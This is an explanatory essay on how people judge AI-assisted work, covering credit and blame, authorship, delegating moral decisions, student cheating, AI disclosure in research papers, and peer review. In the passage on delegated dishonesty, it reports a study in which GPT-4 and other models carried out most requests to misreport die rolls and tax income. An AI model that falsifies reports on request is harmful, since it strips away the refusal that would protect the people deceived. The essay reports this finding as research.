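In all three countries, using a standard model reduced the credit Robin got but didn't detectably reduce the blame. British participants blamed Robin more for using AI. Robin kept most of the credit when using a personalised model, apparently because people saw Robin's past work in the result. In Singapore, too, Robin got 17.6 points more credit for using a personalised model than a standard one, with no detectable difference in blame.

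The columns of this table are better evidence for the asymmetry than a direct comparison of credit with blame. Participants gave more blame than credit in every condition, including the one without AI, so part of that gap is not due to AI. Earp and colleagues also warn that credit and blame were measured on different scales, so 50 points of one may not equal 50 points of the other.

The experiment doesn't fully test the proposed reason, since Robin skimmed the post every time. To show that carelessness causes the blame, researchers would have to vary how carefully Robin reviews the post, for instance by having Robin check every claim against two sources in some versions. The answers also date from the summer of 2023, when far fewer people had used a chatbot at work.

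#### What the asymmetry does to a worker's incentives

The asymmetry gives workers a reason to avoid AI or keep quiet about it, as Earp and colleagues point out. To see how strong a reason, suppose Nadia's colleagues would give her 70 points of credit for a good report she wrote alone and 80 points of blame for one with a serious error. If 80% of her reports are good, she gains on average

0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 80 = 40.

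If she openly uses a standard model, the American results suggest that she will get about 25 points less credit and roughly the same blame. With a share *q* of good reports, she then gains

45*q* − 80(1 − *q*) = 125*q* − 80,

which reaches 40 only when *q* is 0.96. AI would have to cut her rate of serious errors from 20% to 4% before using it openly stopped hurting her reputation. With a personalised model, which cost Robin about 7 points of credit, a fall to 16% would be enough.

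The calculation uses invented starting values, weighs a point of credit the same as a point of blame, and ignores the time she saves. But it shows how a tool that halves dangerous errors, which would be excellent for the town, could still leave the person who admits to using it worse off.

#### Whether the asymmetry is fair

People can judge Nadia this way without contradicting themselves. They give her little credit in March because she did little of the work, and they blame her in June because she didn't check a figure that people's safety depended on. If she had spent two days comparing the report with the engineers' surveys, she would deserve more credit for a good report and less blame for an error she missed despite checking. Much of the skill in such work would then be in the checking, which colleagues who praise only the writing would overlook.

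The judgement becomes unfair when she could not reasonably have found the error, or when her manager gave her ten minutes to approve forty pages. Researchers call such a person a *moral crumple zone* because she absorbs the blame for a system she had little control over, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Commentary in Tech Policy Press accepts that courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited false information from AI, but objects to blaming users alone. Developers design these systems to sound confident, then leave the checking to users with a small disclaimer. If a chatbot invents a weight limit and presents it as fact, the developer is still partly responsible, even if Nadia was negligent.

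### Who can answer for the work

People also often refuse to call AI an author because someone must answer for the work. Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024), in *Authorship and ChatGPT*, argue that ChatGPT isn't an author because it can't promise or assert anything, has no knowledge, beliefs or intentions, and can't take responsibility for its texts. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics (2024) challenges this view with the example of a chatbot that supplies both objections to an argument and replies to them, which would earn a human co-authorship in some settings.

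The dispute persists because a byline is used both to record who contributed to a work and to tell readers whom to hold to account. AI can contribute a great deal but can't be held to account. One of He and colleagues' participants wanted a person to contact, because readers sometimes write to an author with questions. Nadia's council could serve both purposes by naming her as the person responsible and stating separately that AI wrote the text.

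In *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao (2026) proposes a stricter test for human authorship. Authorship depends on whether a person's own reasons shape how the work develops and whether she can reject the direction the system takes by default, not on how many steps she performs herself. By this standard, the writer who couldn't draw but directed every illustration has a good claim to the pictures, while Nadia has hardly any claim to her report. But she sent it round, so she can still be responsible for the damage.

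Naming a responsible person also doesn't ensure that she understands what she is responsible for. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) uses the term "unowned judgment" for a conclusion that nobody is prepared to stand behind. The weight limit in Nadia's report is one, since she could not explain or defend it. Ye contrasts such judgments with the work of journalists in Chinese newsrooms who fully stand behind their articles but hide their use of AI, because colleagues might take it for laziness or weak editing. Asking only whether someone used AI doesn't distinguish these cases. Ye suggests that organisations instead identify the decisions that a person must be able to explain, endorse and correct. For the bridge report, these would include the weight limit but not the wording of the introduction.

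### Handing uncomfortable choices to AI

Nadia lost track of a decision through carelessness, but people can also hand one over because they would rather not make it. Most say that humans should make such decisions. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reviews research that found widespread aversion to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the outcome was good. Eriksson and colleagues' participants likewise disliked the idea of citing AI to justify a break-up, mostly because it reduces accountability. But in several experiments where people faced a real decision and could pass it on, a substantial minority did.

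#### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, a standard test of honesty, participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported the results. They earned one cent per point reported and were free to report a 6 every time.

Some participants made the reports themselves. Others had a computer program make them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed the program. The percentages show how many participants were completely honest.

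| How participants reported the rolls | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports for it to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the program and think of herself as merely ambitious, but she can't write "if the die shows 1, report 6" without knowing that she is asking for a lie. The pattern was almost identical when participants could choose to report the rolls themselves, as about half did.

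The figure for the dial probably overstates how many people meant to cheat. The dial had seven settings, and Köbis and colleagues counted only the one at the accuracy end as honest. A person who chose the next setting, thinking that a little interest in profit was harmless, counted as a partial cheat. But according to Neuroscience News' *When Machines Become Our Moral Loophole*, between a third and a half of those who cheated using the dial chose maximum profit, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. The results also held up when the researchers changed the dial's labels.

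The vagueness of the instructions may matter more than whether they go to a machine. In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, with no detectable difference between those for the human and those for the AI. In a tax-reporting task, participants told the AI to declare slightly less of the income than they told a human to declare (82.9% against 85.0%). Nobody tested the dial with a human assistant, so a boss who gives her staff a vague instruction such as "just get the numbers up" might be just as dishonest.

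Human and AI assistants differed far more in how often they complied than in the instructions they received. In the die task, humans carried out 42% of requests for full cheating, although they earned a bonus for complying, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. An employee who refuses to falsify a report makes her employer either drop the idea or do it personally, and a machine that complies removes that obstacle. The models in these experiments, which also included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are now several generations old, so current models may comply at different rates. The finding about vague instructions is less likely to be out of date because it concerns people.

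#### Choosing which children to help

Hüholt and Szech, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gave people a choice with no correct answer and nothing to gain for themselves. Participants could have $5 go to a charity to protect one child from malaria with a mosquito net, or $7 go to another charity to give vitamin A to seven children. The researchers carried out one in ten of the decisions. Before choosing, participants could pass the decision to an AI or to another participant, depending on their group.

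In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated when they could use AI, compared with 6.75% when they could use a person. In the second, with larger and more representative German and American samples, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. People who found the decision very difficult were much more likely to delegate (41.0%) than those who found it very easy (16.8%).

Hüholt and Szech think that people delegate partly to escape responsibility, and talk themselves into trusting AI so that they can. To test this, they told some participants that the decision was hypothetical. Making the decision real raised delegation to AI from 25.9% to 29.7%, but lowered delegation to a person from 20.7% to 15.9%. People who could delegate to AI also rated its abilities slightly higher when the decision was real (2.81 against 2.63 out of 5), while ratings of AI didn't change among those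 who could delegate to a person. Putting children's health at stake gives people no obvious reason to think better of AI, so the small increase in ratings is some evidence of wishful thinking.

People may have preferred AI largely for the simpler reason that they expected it to make a better decision. They had no reason to think the human alternative, an unknown participant, would choose better than anyone else, but they could suppose that AI would weigh costs and benefits well. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to AI gave a better decision as their reason, compared with 4% of those who delegated to a person. Handing over responsibility was a more common reason for choosing a person (44%) than for choosing AI (19%). People may have been reluctant to admit that motive, or it may have been weaker than Hüholt and Szech suppose. The AI had learned from participants who made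 the decision themselves, so it imitated human judgement, although some people expected it to do better.

#### Keeping more of the money

Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* used a *dictator game*, in which one person divides $10 between herself and a stranger who has no say. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code. Although this took considerably longer, about 35% chose it, and they gave the stranger significantly less than the other participants did.

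Generous people were more likely than selfish people to involve ChatGPT, as one would expect if they had more guilt to avoid. People who held the AI more responsible for the outcome were also more likely to involve it. Both findings count against the possibility that the people who chose to involve ChatGPT were stingier to begin with. Tontrup and Sprigman also ran a version with an ordinary computer program in place of ChatGPT, to separate the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility from the effect of the procedure.

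Delegation doesn't always make people treat each other worse. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* describes experiments in which people could secretly let AI decide for them. They did so 41% of the time on average, but players' payoffs were no lower than when everyone knew they were dealing with a human. People who knew that a partner had chosen to delegate were about as cooperative as when AI had been assigned at random to decide for the partner. Delegation seems most dangerous when someone stands to gain from a bad act and can get AI to do it without explicitly telling it to.

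### How both findings can hold

Most people can believe that humans should make weighty decisions while a good number hand theirs to AI. The simplest explanation is that those who hold the belief and those who delegate may be different people. Even in the second donation experiment, 72% of those offered AI made the choice themselves, which is consistent with a survey finding a majority in favour of human control.

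The same person can also want different things in different roles. Hüholt and Szech cite research on an imagined round of layoffs in which people who had to decide on their own behalf were drawn to AI, mainly to relieve themselves of the burden, while those who might lose their jobs preferred a human. Someone answering a survey about AI in courts or hospitals can easily picture herself as the defendant or the patient, whereas participants in the experiments have an unpleasant decision to make themselves.

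The decisions also differ. People who object to AI in war or medicine are thinking of decisions where a machine's mistake could kill someone, whereas both charities in the donation experiment were good. People can also delegate to AI without much faith in it. Participants who could hand it a real decision still rated its abilities below the middle of the scale. To learn how often people break their own rule, researchers would have to ask them whether AI should be allowed to make a certain decision, and later let the same people choose whether to delegate it.

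None of this shows that handing over a decision removes responsibility for it. A manager who has to dismiss three of her twelve staff could ask AI to summarise everyone's record, check the summary, choose, and explain her reasons to the three people. The AI would be assisting her with a decision she makes herself. If she instead tells it to "optimise the team" and forwards the names it returns, she has still decided to accept those names. But by deciding this way, she has left herself unable to explain the choice, so nobody can tell the three people why they were dismissed.

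Köbis and colleagues recommend that designers avoid interfaces that let people claim ignorance of how the machine will carry out their instructions, and that they always give people the option of doing the task themselves. After participants had tried the die and tax tasks alone, through a human and through AI, 74% said they would rather do the tasks themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

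## Coursework, research papers and the meaning of cheating

A student who has AI write her essay also hands over decisions, such as what to argue and which evidence to trust, but people usually complain that she has cheated. They use that word for at least three different wrongs:

- *breaking a rule* that a teacher, university or journal has set;
- *gaining an unfair advantage* over people who compete for the same marks, places or jobs;
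- *skipping the learning or judgement* that the task exists to produce.

A student who submits a chatbot's essay in a course that forbids AI may commit all three, but each can occur without the others.

Amira's course bans AI at every stage. After finishing her essay, she asks a chatbot to alphabetize her references. She has broken the rule, but she has gained no advantage over her classmates and skipped no learning, because alphabetizing references earns no marks and would have taught her nothing.

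Ben's course encourages students to get AI feedback on their drafts. He pays for a better model than his classmates can afford, works hard to address its criticisms and learns a lot. He then narrowly wins the year's only scholarship over a classmate who used a free model. Ben followed the rules and learned from the feedback, so the unfairness is probably the university's fault, not his. AI use does vary with background. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 59% of British undergraduates from better-off households had used AI to generate text, compared with 51% of those from households where the main earner did manual work or had no job. Cost may not explain the gap, since free chatbots exist.

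Chloe, a student nurse, has to write a weekly reflection on her work with patients. The module is pass or fail, everyone passes, and the rules allow any use of AI. She has a chatbot write every reflection and says so. She breaks no rule, gains no advantage over other students and deceives nobody, but she never does the reflecting herself. If she were studying poetry for pleasure, only she would lose out, but as a nurse she will have patients who rely on what the course was supposed to teach her.

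### How students justify their AI use

*It's OK Because* (Kim, Toyama and colleagues, 2026) examines which uses of AI students themselves consider acceptable. The researchers interviewed 20 undergraduates from 12 American universities who used AI for writing assignments at least sometimes. The students shared logs of their conversations with AI. Fourteen also provided their course's AI policy and five provided their finished essays, so the researchers could compare some of what students said with what they had done.

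Kim and colleagues found that a norm about AI use can sit in five places:

1. what the teacher intends;
2. the written rule;
3. the student's reading of that rule;
4. the student's own standard;
5. what the student actually does.

All five can differ. One student's syllabus allowed AI for generating ideas, and the student took this as permission to paste AI text into an essay. The teacher presumably didn't mean that, but the syllabus didn't rule it out. One of the researchers, who also teaches, had to teach a course several times before their written policy matched what they wanted. Other students understood that AI was banned but followed their own standard because they thought the ban was unrealistic or unhelpful. A few said AI was fine as long as they didn't copy its text, although their logs and essays suggested they had copied it, two of them without realising.

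A teacher who writes a vague rule shares the blame when students misread it, but a student who understands the rule and ignores it can't blame the wording.

The students gave 23 different justifications for using AI, which Kim and colleagues grouped into six classes.

| Class | Number of justifications | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI use has no victim | 2 | Copying from AI doesn't steal any person's idea |
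| AI contributes too little to matter | 3 | The assignment is only busywork |
| The student contributed beforehand | 3 | She wrote the prompts, so the essay follows her directions |
| The student contributed afterwards | 4 | She paraphrased the AI's essay sentence by sentence |
| The student isn't responsible | 6 | Everyone else in the class does it |
| AI use brings benefits | 5 | Four hours of work now takes 30 minutes |

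Few of these justifications address all three wrongs. The claim that copying from AI has no victim addresses the charge of stealing from another author, but a classmate who gets a lower mark can still complain. "Everyone does it" partly addresses that classmate's complaint, because AI gives nobody an edge if the whole class uses it equally. It doesn't address the complaint about lost learning, since a whole class can fail to learn something.

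The most common justification was that the assignment was busywork. This can be a good reason, because a student who skips an exercise that teaches nothing misses no learning. But a student who hasn't done an exercise can't easily tell what it would have taught her. Some students said the essay was theirs because the ideas or prompts were, much as Sarah Roth defended her wedding toast. Whether that defense works depends on what the essay was for. A writing course usually exists to teach students to work out an idea in sentences, which is a different skill from having the idea.

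Kim and colleagues call all 23 justifications rationalizations, which is too harsh a label for some of them. A student who checks every fact and cites the original sources has a reasonable justification if the course permits AI and the assignment is meant to test her research.

#### Students who broke their own standards

Some students believed their use of AI was wrong. One wanted to obey a teacher who forbade any use of AI, but used it anyway and said the ban was only "creating moral conflict". Another said of teachers who don't want AI used, "I'm still gonna do it, but I'm lying to them now". A third pasted in an AI-written conclusion and described weighing morals against time. Some students who broke a standard did not seem distressed, and some treated ethics as one consideration that an upcoming exam could outweigh.

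Students also hid uses that they considered acceptable. Some argued that paraphrasing made the text their own, but still ran it through an AI detector before submitting it. One student's teacher allowed AI if students attached their prompts, but the student attached only the first few because 25 screenshots would have looked crazy. These students may have felt guilty, or they may have felt they had done nothing wrong but expected their teachers to think less of them.

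During the interviews, 15 of the 20 students switched between justifications or contradicted themselves. Kim and colleagues infer that students often find their reasons after they have acted, and some students admitted that they had never thought about the ethics before. But many people would try several defences if questioned about their own conduct for an hour, so the interviews are weak evidence of what students were thinking when they opened the chatbot.

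Twenty interviews can't show how common a justification is, and they can miss the rarer ones altogether. If one in ten students like these would offer a particular justification, the chance of hearing it at least once in 20 randomly chosen interviews is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

The chance is about 0.33 for a justification that only one in 50 would offer. These students were volunteers, not a random sample, and three quarters of them were women. Kim and colleagues also left out students who rarely or never use AI for writing, who may well have the strongest objections. The researchers interviewed no teachers, so they had to infer what teachers intended.

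### What larger groups of students accept

Stephenson and Armstrong's survey covered 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the United Kingdom in December 2025, with results weighted to represent students nationally. Of those surveyed, 94% had used AI in some way for assessed work. The table shows how many had used it for particular purposes, and how many ticked each purpose as one they would typically consider acceptable.

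| Use of AI for assessed work | Have done it | Consider it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising an article | 49% | 50% |
| Suggesting research ideas | 40% | 46% |
| Structuring one's thoughts | 39% | 43% |
| Generating text that one edits before including it | 25% | 23% |
| Including AI text directly | 12% | 15% |

Far fewer students accept delegating work to AI than accept using it for help, but the share who accept unedited AI text has grown from 3% in 2024 to 6% in 2025 and 15% in this survey. The list of options changed between years, so the figures aren't quite comparable. Leaving an option unticked also doesn't mean that a student thinks the use is wrong, because she may think it depends on the assignment.

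The survey also asked what put students off using AI. The most common answer, at 42%, was fear that the university would accuse them of cheating. Only 20% said they would learn more without AI, and 19% said using it was unfair to students who didn't. Some of those who feared an accusation were innocent, so these figures don't show that students care more about being caught than about doing wrong. One student reported worrying constantly about AI detectors despite never having used AI to write an assignment. Others resented classmates who used it, and one complained, "They're scoring higher for not even doing their own work".

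American students seem to define cheating narrowly. RAND, a research organisation, surveyed more than 1,000 students aged 12 to 29 in December 2025. According to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026), 45% considered it cheating to get direct answers to homework from AI. Nearly 80% said that using AI to understand an assignment wasn't cheating, and 72% said the same of brainstorming. But 67% thought that using AI for schoolwork harmed critical thinking, so at least 22% believed this and still didn't consider even getting direct answers cheating. They must see skipping the learning as a different kind of fault, or as no fault. Similarly, the students Kim and colleagues interviewed didn't seem to see damage to their own learning as an ethical matter, and one said that by using AI you are mostly "hurting yourself".

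Younger students are often unsure of the rules. In Common Sense Media's nationally representative survey of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in April and May 2026, 35% didn't know or didn't understand their school's rules on AI (*Teens in the AI Era*, 2026). Among those who used AI for schoolwork, 25% sometimes used an AI answer unchanged, 31% rewrote the answer to sound like themselves, and 39% felt they were missing out on learning. Rewriting an answer may make AI use harder to detect, but students don't always do it for that reason. Some in Kim and colleagues' study believed that they learned by paraphrasing.

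In a Pew Research Center survey, nearly 60% of teenagers said that students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often, The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) reports. They may be overestimating, like the university students who estimated that 90% of their peers used AI. But even a mistaken belief that cheating is common supports the excuse that everyone does it.

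### Is AI any worse than a tutor or a calculator?

Several students in Kim and colleagues' study argued that AI only does what a university already permits. One said that the writing centre "does the same thing" as ChatGPT. The implied argument is that students may get help from a tutor and AI gives the same help, so they may get it from AI too.

The argument has some force against a rule that bans AI but allows a tutor to give the same help. Such a rule needs a justification, for example that teachers can trust the writing centre's staff not to write the essay. But the argument doesn't entitle a student to break the rule while it stands. AI is also fairer than tutoring, because students whose parents could never pay for a tutor can use a free chatbot.

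Whether help from a tutor or an AI supports learning depends on the kind of help. Either can help a student cheat by writing her essay, or leave the thinking to her by asking "what is your evidence for that?" Common Sense Media cites a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which found that general-purpose AI could harm high school students' learning, while AI designed to tutor led to higher grades and better retention. A Stanford review described by K-12 Dive also found tools that give hints more promising than chatbots that give answers. However, the evidence is thin, because only 20 of the more than 1,100 papers the review examined had measured AI's effects on students or teachers.

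A good tutor also tells students when they are wrong. Stephenson and Armstrong describe a study in which medical students practised diagnosing virtual patients with or without an AI tool, and with or without feedback from lecturers. Those who had both did best. Those who had AI without feedback scored lowest and were the most confident, so they would have been poor judges of whether AI was as good as a tutor.

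Heather Schwartz, who co-directs the RAND panel that surveyed students, thinks even a good explanation can come too early. In Prothero (2026), *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills*, she defends what she calls first-draft thinking, the struggle to start on a blank page or a maths problem. AI that suggests how to begin is "still removing that step for you", she says. If she is right, brainstorming with AI, which most students consider innocent, may harm their thinking more than having it correct a finished draft. A human tutor who helps too quickly would do the same damage, but students can turn to a chatbot every time they start an assignment.

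Schools allow calculators for some tasks and forbid them for others. A physics student may use one in an exam that tests whether she can choose the right equation, while a seven-year-old learning her multiplication tables may not. Kim and colleagues liken giving students free AI tools to giving calculators to children at that stage. A tool is harmless to learning when it does something the task isn't meant to teach. Students rarely misuse a calculator by accident, since it only does arithmetic and they still have to decide what to calculate. A chatbot can supply the argument as well as the wording, so a student can easily let it do more than she intended.

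The same principle applies to proofreading. Correcting a student's verbs in a French exercise does her work for her, but if she is writing a chemistry report, she still has to do the chemistry herself. Most research papers are like the chemistry report, because readers want to know what the researchers found, not how well they write English.

### Research papers and the duty to disclose

Researchers seem to reason this way. Nature surveyed about 5,000 of them in 2025. According to the World Economic Forum, 90% were comfortable with AI for editing or translation, while 65% supported AI-assisted writing and about a third considered it unethical. *Nature survey on #genAI*, from the publishers' association STM, reports no clear consensus on how researchers should use AI in writing and reviewing papers or disclose that use.

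In Nature's survey, 17% of mid-career researchers admitted to having had AI write part of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47% hadn't done so but would be willing to, as *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* reports. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70% had a policy on AI, nearly always one that permits its use but requires disclosure.

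He and Bu, at Peking University, then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that AI had helped with the writing. They found 76, or about 0.1%. Many of the other papers contained no AI writing, so they had nothing to disclose. In the first quarter of 2025, 0.43% of papers disclosed AI help. He and Bu estimate from word patterns that about 40 papers showed signs of AI for each one that disclosed it, which implies signs of AI in roughly 17% of papers (0.43% × 40).

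The 40-to-1 ratio may overstate the concealment. The method estimates AI use across large groups of papers, can misclassify formulaic or non-native English as AI text, and can't distinguish polishing from ghostwriting. He and Bu also looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but a few journals collect them through a cover letter or submission form. Still, these problems would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

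Journal policies made little visible difference. AI text increased at about the same rate in journals with and without one. Two thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in journals with a policy, but that is roughly the share we would expect if policies had no effect, because so many journals have one. He and Bu didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to have an effect.

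#### Shame or a sense that it is trivial

He and Bu suggest that researchers may not disclose AI use because they fear that editors and reviewers will doubt their originality, and Times Higher Education put this explanation in its headline, *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026). The fear would be reasonable, given the disclosure penalty in other kinds of work, but the study didn't measure it. *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* surveyed 158 people who study eating disorders and found that 70% used AI for research tasks. Two thirds of those users hadn't disclosed it in their papers, mainly because, they said, the use was too minor to mention. That may be true, since proofreading was the most common use. Students in Kim and colleagues' study said the same about busywork. But it is also easier to give this reason in a survey than to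 admit to being ashamed.

Computer scientists disclose far more. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosure statements in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to one AI conference and 40% of the 3,216 accepted at another. One conference encouraged authors to add a separate section on AI use, and the other let them answer on a checklist. Asking directly probably increases disclosure, but using AI is also ordinary and less stigmatized in their field.

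Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it was to disclose AI use in 21 research tasks, on a scale from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always necessary). Respondents thought disclosure was much more necessary when AI contributed to the science than when it helped with the prose. Generating artificial data scored 4.02 and proposing new hypotheses 3.54, while editing a paper for readability scored below 2.5. Ratings rose by 0.49 points when the AI did most of the work with little supervision, and fell by 0.44 when the researcher did most of it and checked the output closely.

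Most of the actual statements were about the prose. At the larger conference, 96.5% mentioned editing and 2.1% mentioned artificial data. Editing is a much more common use, so this doesn't necessarily mean that authors disclose minor uses and hide major ones. But some statements seem to be a formality. One appeared word for word in 95 submissions by different authors, and an AI detector classified it as AI-written. In it, the authors said that they had used AI only to polish the language and that they took full responsibility. This could be true of all 95 papers, but a reader has little reason to think that their authors considered the question.

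Disclosure can also be unfair to the people who benefit most from editing. Mohapatra and Pruthi warn that an author who discloses using AI for translation may reveal that English isn't her first language, which could bias reviewers against her. They suggest hiding such statements until the review is over. Few readers feel misled when they learn that AI corrected an author's grammar, so a journal would lose little by not requiring authors to disclose it.

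### Why reviewing is different

Before accepting a paper, a journal usually asks other researchers in the field to judge it, a process known as *peer review*. In 2025, the physics publisher IOP Publishing asked about 350 physical scientists how they would feel if a reviewer used AI on a paper they had co-authored. *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025) reports that 57% would be unhappy if AI wrote the review and 42% if AI augmented it. By contrast, 90% accepted AI editing in Nature's survey, though the two surveys asked different people, so their figures aren't strictly comparable.

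The most likely reason is that a reviewer is expected to give their own judgement. Readers of a paper can examine its data and arguments, which are just as sound if AI smoothed the sentences. But an editor who asks Dr Osei to review a paper on superconductors will rely on her opinion partly because of her experience. If she sends a chatbot's opinion under her name, the editor will wrongly believe that an expert has assessed the paper. One respondent to IOP Publishing pointed out that authors can get AI's view themselves, and that when they ask for peer review they "expect an honest review from the researcher".

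This explains why reviewers can use AI for some things and not others. If Dr Osei reads the paper, decides that its central measurement is unreliable and has AI correct her English, the editor still gets her judgement. Most reviewers who use AI seem to do something like this. Of the 113 respondents who had used it for reviewing, 73 had used it to improve the language of a finished review, while only 6 had uploaded a whole paper and asked for a report. The 46 who had used it to digest or summarise the paper are harder to classify. A summary can help a reviewer find her way around a long paper, but if she reads nothing else, she is judging the summary rather than the paper.

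Using AI for peer review can involve all three wrongs. IOP Publishing notes that most publishers forbid reviewers to upload manuscripts to consumer AI tools, chiefly because the manuscripts are confidential. A reviewer who does so breaks a rule even if she ignores the output. If she submits an AI-written report, she gets credit for reviewing a paper she may not have read, while her colleagues spend their own time reviewing properly. She also fails to exercise the judgement she was asked to provide.

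Some objections to AI reviews are practical. A secure tool would deal with confidentiality, and better models could fix the problem many of IOP Publishing's respondents complained about, that AI reviews were generic or missed the physics. To find out how many people would still object, a survey would have to ask about an AI reviewer that caught more errors than a human one. Some authors would surely welcome such a reviewer. An editor could openly commission its report and send it to them alongside the human ones, so that nobody would mistake it for Dr Osei's opinion.

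## Whether people keep to their limits, and whether the limits last

A reviewer can believe that she owes authors her own judgement and still send the editor a chatbot's report the night before a deadline. People also break their own limits in private life. The artist Olivia Tai put out a box in San Francisco's Alamo Square with a sign that read "Confession box: Everyone has an AI secret". ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes notes that passers-by left. Someone who had used AI to win an argument wrote, "not proud, but I won". Another person had ChatGPT "date" a boyfriend by writing every text to him. Others had AI write a break-up text and a letter for a girlfriend's grandmother's 80th birthday.

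Tai has put the box out more than twelve times, in Denver, New York and around San Francisco, and thinks that people who "confess" to using AI feel at least a little guilty about it. But the sign asked for secrets, so people who felt fine about their AI use had little reason to write anything, and some who did write may have been playing along for fun. The notes show that some people use AI for the kinds of messages that participants in experiments judge most harshly, but not how many people do.

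### How common it is

YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) gives national figures for the United States. In April 2026, 1,082 adults each answered questions about 15 tasks chosen at random from a list of 23, so about 700 people responded for each task.

| Task | Have used AI for it | Would consider it | Would not consider it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating or editing images | 31% | 26% | 37% |
| Drafting or proofreading text | 24% | 32% | 39% |
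| Writing an email to someone | 20% | 23% | 52% |
| Homework | 15% | 27% | 48% |
| Poetry or lyrics | 13% | 24% | 56% |
| Coding | 11% | 25% | 52% |

More people ruled out having AI write an email than having it draft or proofread text, as one would expect if people mind handing over a task more than getting help with it. But just as many ruled out using AI to code, probably because most of them never write code. The people who answered "would not consider it" therefore include some who have no use for AI in that task, as well as some who think using it would be wrong.

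Few people let AI do all the writing. In the same survey, 41% said they used AI to help them write, if only rarely, and 14% of those, or about 6% of all adults, had sent whole AI-written documents or messages without editing them. The figures in YouGov's *Writing and AI* (2025), from seven months earlier, work out to about 3% of adults. The practice seems to be spreading, but each survey included only a few hundred people who wrote with AI, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

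Chat logs would be better evidence than people's memories. Two of the undergraduates who shared their logs for *It's OK Because* had copied AI text without realising it. But a log shows only what someone asked for. A man who requests a love letter may send it, rewrite it or decide not to send it, so researchers would also need to see any message his girlfriend received.

### Why breaking a limit doesn't make it insincere

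TechRadar's *1 in 8 Brits have used AI to write their Christmas cards* describes a survey of 2,000 British adults, 80% of whom said that a handwritten card felt more special than a digital message. The survey doesn't show that people who used AI acted against their own views. The 12.5% who had used AI and the 80% who found handwritten cards more special add up to only 92.5%, so the two groups may not overlap at all. Even someone in both groups could have copied out the AI's words by hand.

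People may sincerely hold a belief and still act against it. If a man thinks he should visit his mother every week but goes once a month, his guilt about the missed visits is evidence that he believes he should go. Some of the students who broke their own rules on AI also spoke of moral conflict.

People's behavior is better evidence of how strongly they hold a belief than of whether they hold it sincerely. A woman who writes her own thank-you notes when it takes ten minutes, but uses a chatbot when she has sixty to write after her wedding, does value writing them herself, just not enough to spend a weekend on it. To show that she was insincere, we would need to know that she condemns other people for using AI, uses it without regret, and wouldn't mind receiving an AI-written note herself. Survey researchers rarely ask the same person about all three.

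### Different expectations of oneself and others

People don't expect others to share their scruples. When Purcell and colleagues asked Americans how likely they were to use AI communication tools, the average answer was 40 out of 100. Those asked how likely other people were to use them gave an average answer of 71.

Participants' expectations of their own use also followed their principles more closely than their expectations of other people's use did. When they rated a tool 10 points more acceptable, they were about 8 points more likely to expect to use it themselves, but only 3 points more likely to expect others to use it. In effect, they assumed that other people would use such tools whether or not it was acceptable.

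Purcell and colleagues conclude that people overestimate how much others use AI. The sample was representative, so if everyone had predicted accurately, the average predictions for participants' own use and for others' use should have been similar. But participants may also have underestimated their own future use or been reluctant to admit to it. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, adds that the data come from 2021 and 2022, and that participants had to decide for themselves whether "others" meant friends or strangers.

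Participants in Zhu and Molnar's study guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used AI for messages, which was probably close to the truth or slightly too high. Nine months later, only 37% of the adults in YouGov's national sample said they ever used AI to help them write. Zhu and Molnar concluded instead that the guess was too low, because 46% of their participants had used AI for messages in the previous two weeks, but these participants seem to have been unusually keen users.

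A low opinion of other people can also be accurate. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), 80% of high school students believed that many or almost all of their classmates used AI in ways their teachers wouldn't approve of, and 75% admitted doing so themselves.

These expectations can affect whether the limits last. Someone who writes her own cover letters without AI may start using it too if she believes that all the other applicants do, even if most don't. Purcell and colleagues warn that pessimism about other people's AI use could be self-fulfilling in this way.

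### Does experience wear objections down?

Studies conflict on whether familiarity with AI makes people more accepting of it. In Eriksson and colleagues' survey, people who had tried a use of AI tended to find it more acceptable, and Purcell and colleagues found that acceptance of AI tools rose with familiarity. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), users had overwhelmingly positive opinions of generative AI's capabilities and impact, while most non-users had negative ones. Only 6.5% of participants were non-users, however. The engineers at Microsoft, nearly all of whom used AI themselves, did not rate colleagues lower for using it.

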